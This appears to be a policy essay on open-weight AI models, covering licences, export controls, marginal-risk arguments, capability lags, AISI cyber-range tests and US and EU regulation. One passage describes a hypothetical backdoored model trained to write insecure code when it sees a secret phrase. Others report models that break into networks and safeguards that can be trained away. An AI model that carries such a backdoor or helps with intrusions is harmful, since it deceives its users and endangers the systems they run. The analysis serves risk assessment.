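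Lambert says that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Users outside China therefore depend heavily on a few Chinese companies, and on what Beijing lets those companies publish. In July, Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

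On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts anything already released openly and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, cites an account linked to state television, which said that two companies had already registered and gained the right to release models openly. The account also said the rules set thresholds for large models, including one of 2 trillion weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion and Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model has 2.4 trillion, so successors of the same size would exceed that threshold.

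American limits on chips, and measures to stop companies from training on the output of American models, may delay the next models from Moonshot and Z.ai until 2027, according to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models*. People who have downloaded Moonshot's Kimi K3 can keep using it, but they depend on Moonshot to make Kimi K4.

### What the licences allow

The MIT and Apache licences are both permissive, though Apache also grants rights to relevant patents. Llama's licence was stricter. It banned certain uses for everyone, and companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out also needed Meta's permission. The Open Source Initiative does not consider licences with such limits open source.

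In 2026 several Chinese developers added licence limits aimed at companies that sell access to other people's models. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) compares several of these licences, and Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) quotes Moonshot's.

| Model | Main terms | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | MIT | Huxiu |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | eWeek |
| MiniMax M3 | Separate licence for products earning over $20 million a year | Huxiu |
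| Kimi K3 | Separate agreement for companies that sell access to models and have revenue over $20 million in any 12 months | Willison |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Like Kimi K3, but over $50 million, and also covering coding and office assistants | eWeek, Huxiu |
| Muse Spark Open | Separate licence for companies with revenue over $20 million a month; "Built with Muse" label; list of forbidden uses | Lambert |

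Kimi K3's limit applies to a company's total revenue, however little of it comes from Kimi. As Huxiu points out, a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models owes nothing, while a large cloud company may need an agreement from the first day. Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3, according to Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026).

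Charging for the model also makes it easier to ban. Interconnected cites the lawyer Peter Harrell, who thinks courts might not let the American government stop companies from using weights they have downloaded. The government has clearer powers to block a contract with a Chinese company, because that is an ordinary business deal.

### Forks after a licence change

Software companies had the same dispute with cloud companies years earlier, and users responded by forking the software. Terraform, a program for setting up servers and networks automatically, was open source until August 2023, when its owner, HashiCorp, adopted a licence that forbade competing services. Several companies that relied on Terraform copied the last open version, and their fork, OpenTofu, joined the Linux Foundation in September. These companies pledged the equivalent of 18 full-time engineers for five years. HashiCorp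 kept the restrictive licence when IBM bought the company in 2025.

Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, dropped its open-source licence in March 2024. Within about a week, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others were backing a fork called Valkey. It had a much easier start than OpenTofu, the fork of Terraform, because many of the people who wrote Redis worked outside the company, whereas HashiCorp's staff had written most of Terraform. Brockmeier (2024), in the LWN article *The race to replace Redis*, found that Redis's own staff had made only about a fifth of recent commits, while Tencent's had made about a quarter.

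In May 2025 Redis added an open-source licence, the Affero GPL, to the restricted licences it already offered. Its chief executive admitted that the earlier move to restricted licences had hurt relations with the community, but said it had achieved its aim because Amazon and Google were now maintaining their own fork. The fork protected users and may have pushed Redis back towards open source, but it did not really defeat the company. Linux users are safer from the start because thousands of people own the copyright in the kernel, so no company could change its licence alone.

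### What a fork of a model would need

A model's users can also keep the last version released under good licence terms, and even improve it. Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, built its main model on Kimi's weights (Tunguz, 2026, *Cursor, Kimi & the Open Source Imperative*). But a copy of the weights does not come with the people, data and equipment that produced them. OpenTofu's developers could read Terraform's code and continue from there, whereas someone who wants a successor to Kimi K3 usually has to train a new model from the beginning.

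Computing power may not be the biggest obstacle. Meta has not announced how many tokens it used to train Muse Spark Open, which uses 42 billion weights at a time. Training a similar model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token. That is almost twice as many as Marin's largest run, and would cost about $12 million at the same assumed price. A group of companies could afford this, since OpenTofu's 18 engineers would cost $18 million over five years at $200,000 each per year.

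That estimate leaves out failed experiments, data and post-training, the last of which has held Marin back. The group would also have to pay most of these costs again for each new generation. Redis had skilled contributors at other companies, but when a company develops a model privately, hardly any outsiders know how to make the next one.

### Does openness help the largest companies?

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that openness alone will not break up the concentration of power in AI. They accept that open models can be more transparent and easier to reuse and adapt. But building or running a large model still requires computing power, data and skilled labour, which a few companies control. Those companies can benefit from outsiders' unpaid work on tools such as PyTorch, and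 can use the language of openness to argue against regulation.

The case is strongest for computing power. As Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* explains, a company that downloads weights avoids the cost of research but still has to pay for processors every time a customer uses the model. Cloud companies can therefore profit from models they did nothing to create. The case is weaker for tools, because Meta gave up ownership of PyTorch, and the company's rivals now do more of the work on it.

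The restricted licences may spread the money more widely than the MIT licence does, because they require the largest hosts to pay. SiliconFlow, the leading independent seller of model access in China, earned about $7.7 million in 2025 and would fall below all the limits in the table. But Interconnected argues that Moonshot's limit is so low that it covers almost every cloud platform that resells models.

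Downloadable weights still give users some protection that a closed service does not, because the developer cannot delete a model from a customer's own computers. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users could only complain until the company brought it back. This protection is most useful to people who can afford computers capable of running the model. Meta says Muse Spark Open runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop machines, but Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, too much for most businesses' equipment.

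Customers without such equipment can switch to another host, which limits how far the developer can raise its price. On 13 August 2026 DeepSeek released new V4-Pro weights under the MIT licence and raised its own peak price for a million tokens of output from 6 yuan to 27, according to Huxiu. If another company can run the model for 15 yuan, it can charge 20 and take DeepSeek's customers. Liang has told investors that outsiders can't match DeepSeek's costs, but a price more than four times as high gives them much more room to undercut it. A restricted licence may weaken this protection. When Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, Willison found seven hosts offering the model, most at exactly Moonshot's price.

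## Does the case for open code hold for powerful model weights?

Most of the arguments for open code also apply to open weights, but the argument that faults can be fixed after release largely fails. When developers fix a dangerous fault in the kernel, nearly everyone who runs it wants the new version. If a model turns out to be good at helping criminals, the criminals will want to keep the old version even if developers release a safer one. Most models can't do enough harm for this to matter much, so the dispute is mainly about releasing the few most capable models.

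### Inspection, repair, independence and innovation

Outsiders can inspect a model's weights, though not in the way they inspect code. Anyone who has the weights can run tests that the developer didn't think of, without asking permission, and can record what happens inside the model while it works. Some safety research requires such access, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models.)

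But nobody can read weights as a programmer reads code, so testers have to make the model misbehave to find a flaw. Suppose a developer has secretly trained a model to write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain five-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible phrases, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about ten million years to try them all. Public training data would make such tampering easier to find, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for.

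Repair works much less well for open weights than for open code. A kernel patch mainly protects the person who installs it, whereas a model's safeguards often protect other people from its user. Anyone with the weights can train those safeguards away. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anybody switch to it, and every model others have built on the old weights needs its own repair. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban accounts and withdraw the model.

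Nobody can recall released weights, so it can make sense to wait before releasing them. Suppose a release would bring benefits worth 10 a month, but there is a 5% chance that the model has a dangerous ability, which would do harm worth 1,000. Testing for three more months would forgo 30 in benefits. If the tests have an 80% chance of revealing the danger, they prevent 40 in harm on average (5% × 80% × 1,000), so waiting is worthwhile. If the chance of danger is only 2%, they prevent 16, which is less than the 30 forgone, so releasing the model at once is better.

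Independence from a single supplier carries over best, at least until users want a newer model than the one they downloaded.

People also adapt open models to needs that no company would pay to meet. Mozilla cites East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases with a model small enough to run offline on a phone, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori. Neither project needs the most powerful models, so limits on releasing those would not affect either project directly. The limits might still affect both later, because developers often improve small models by training them on the output of large ones.

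### Too dangerous to release, or no worse than what exists?

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, though they did not object to releasing most models. They expected developers to build models that could help people do extreme harm, such as making biological weapons or attacking infrastructure. Once such a model was released, users could remove its safeguards, and nobody could undo the release. They also thought developers could provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as paying outsiders to look for faults or giving researchers special access.

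The argument is weakest in its claim that the benefits can be provided in other ways. A researcher with special access still depends on the company's goodwill, and a hospital needs the weights if it wants to keep running a model after the developer has withdrawn it.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. Suppose 100 frauds would succeed each year with existing tools, 120 if fraudsters could also misuse a closed chatbot, and 125 if they could download an open model as well. The marginal risk of releasing the open model is 5 frauds a year.

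*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method:

1. Say exactly who might do what harm, and how.
2. Estimate how much of that harm would happen without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of how much risk the release would add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

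When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier research, they found too little evidence to measure the marginal risk of many kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, though they thought the risk was low in some cases. They saw much clearer evidence of harm from open image generators, which people were already using to make fake intimate pictures.

OpenAI reasoned in a similar way before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025. It tested how much the models could help with biology in the worst case and found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. It concluded that the release might add a little risk but would not significantly advance what the best models could do.

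The trouble with this reasoning is that every release raises the baseline for judging the next one. If each of ten releases adds 5% to the existing risk, each looks harmless, but together they raise the risk by 63%. Someone therefore has to track the total risk as well as what each new release adds.

The two positions are more compatible than they look, because Seger and colleagues were mostly writing about future models, while Kapoor and colleagues were assessing the evidence on models that existed at the time. They disagree more about what to do when evidence is missing. People who worry most about irreversible harm want developers to show that a powerful model is safe enough before they release it, while those who focus on marginal risk want evidence of added harm before anyone restricts a release.

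### What a closed model can do to a network

There is now much more evidence about cyberattacks than Kapoor and colleagues had. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported tests of two closed OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain control of the systems in its research section. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

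The attacks were cheap. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The results are therefore a better guide to what could happen if somebody released equally capable weights, because the developer could not then enforce any safeguards. The results don't show what a criminal could do through OpenAI's public service.

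The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security staff responded, the computers lacked recent patches, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is needed to estimate the marginal risk. So the test is strong evidence that the models have the ability, but not of how many extra break-ins an open release would cause.

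### How far behind are open models?

Researchers measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general ability. The research group Epoch AI has a similar index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) describes a separate comparison of cyber skills by its researchers. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they would take a person.

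| What was compared | Date or period | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Since January 2026 | Best available (average) | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | Leading models | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| General ability | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, US models only | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |
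| Cyber skills | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cyber skills | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |

The lag grows even when nobody releases anything. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model reached the same score. By 3 December no open model had beaten it, so the lag had grown by 29 days. These figures also compare only models the public can use. Companies may have had better ones in private for some time.

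A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long. Mozilla estimated that the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so its lag estimate of 4.4 months means tasks about 1.74 times as long. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time for cyber tasks at 4.7 months as of February 2026. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that closed models can handle cyber tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

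### What can defenders do with the time?

Keeping a model closed therefore tends to delay open access to its abilities, not prevent it. Other companies learn what is possible, copy published methods, train on the closed model's answers and buy better processors. If open-weight models follow GPT-6.2 Astra by four to seven months, counting from AISI's announcement, then between April and July 2027 somebody will release one that can break into a network like Zero Energy.

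That date is only a projection. AISI warned in July that its measurements did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that closed models had made since April. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The lag also depends on a few companies, and would probably grow if Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing their best weights.

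AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. A company with early access to a closed model can use it to find flaws in its own software and fix them before attackers have an equally good model. Governments can warn power companies and hospitals, and software makers can persuade customers to install updates.

A four-month lag leaves little time to find and fix bugs. The median kernel bug in Qu's data survived for 0.7 years, about twice as long. At the rate recorded for Anthropic's Project Glasswing, open-source maintainers would fix only about 124 of the project's findings in four months, although the work can go faster when companies pay for it.

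The value of a delay depends on how fast people can defend themselves. Developers can sometimes write and distribute a software patch within days, but a new vaccine usually takes much longer than four months to develop and distribute. A delay that is useful against cyberattacks may therefore be nearly useless against a biological threat.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that progress in open-weight models had settled the question of whether to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos model. If open models will soon be as good, the restriction seems pointless. That conclusion is too strong, because a temporary restriction can still do a lot of good if people use the time to repair things instead of assuming the restriction will last.

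### American policy since 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights yet. President Biden had asked for this advice in an executive order the previous October. NTIA considered the marginal risk, meaning the additional risk that open weights create, and thought there was too little evidence to justify limits or to rule them out for good. It recommended collecting evidence, testing models and being ready to act if the risks grew.

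President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged companies to release open models. The government still does some of the testing that NTIA wanted, such as the joint evaluation of Kimi K3.

The argument about limits resumed in July 2026, when the Trump administration considered banning or restricting open-weight models, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). Nvidia, which has an interest in open models because people who run their own need processors, organised an open letter opposing such measures. OpenAI and Google signed within days of publication, but Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, though Masnick argues that the restrictions it did support would remove most of what makes open models useful.

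Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the administration instead exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary safety review of the most advanced models. This exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing a model after its open release is too late to prevent that release.

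Competition with China explains much of the policy. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reports that a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in September. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority. If developers will use open weights anyway, they may as well use ones whose makers took some care, though criminals can still choose more dangerous models.

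### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals, none of which is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison describes no exemption or separate rule for open weights, so the general rules would presumably apply to them too.

- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This suits open weights best, because the government would decide before anyone could download them.
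- **The FRONTIER Act** would rely on independent organisations to evaluate models, as MONITOR would, but sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer would have more freedom to judge for itself whether its weights were safe to release.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, require models to meet safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

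Liability could be a particular problem for open weights. If a stranger modifies a model and it then breaks into a hospital's computers, a court would have to decide whether the original developer was responsible. A developer that can't monitor users or withdraw its model might decide not to release it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. Safe harbours normally protect companies from liability if they meet certain conditions, so its effect would depend largely on how much testing it required.

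The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also want emergency powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). An emergency order could shut down a hosted service within hours, but it couldn't remove weights from thousands of private computers.

American law also has little power over a Chinese company that publishes weights in China. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if applied at the right points, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. For example, a government can restrict the sale of chips needed to train the next model much more easily than it can restrict copies of a model already published.

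### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, with information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The developer then doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but it must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

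Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if some users must buy a separate commercial one. Kimi K3's licence would therefore probably not qualify, although anyone can download the weights.

The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Marin's largest run used about a quarter of that amount. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not its weights are public. The Act does not forbid releasing the weights of such a model, but the developer would have to explain how it can control the risks afterwards. A fixed threshold becomes a poorer guide to danger as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing.

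### Options between open and closed

In a staged release, a developer publishes a model gradually and watches for problems. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, releasing the smallest version in February and the largest in November, after it had found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published their own copy of the large version, so the delay mostly gave time for study.

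Developers can also offer a hosted version first and publish the weights later, much as Meta did with Muse Spark. The delay lets a company fix obvious faults while it still controls the model. But people who plan to misuse the model have good reason to wait for the weights, so a few months without incident on a monitored service may be falsely reassuring.

Some developers try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that safeguards have less to block. This is more promising for biology, where most users don't need the dangerous details, than for computer security, where finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. AISI says that no current method guarantees safety, though several together could reduce the risk considerably.

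Vetted access lets approved people use a powerful model while its weights stay private. Seger and colleagues favoured this kind of arrangement for models too risky to release, and Project Glasswing takes this approach with Mythos. Vetted access gives defenders a head start, and the developer can cut off anyone who abuses it. But the developer usually decides who gets access, and it may favour large customers over critics or small projects. It could easily miss someone like Lasse Collin, who maintained xz alone and unpaid.
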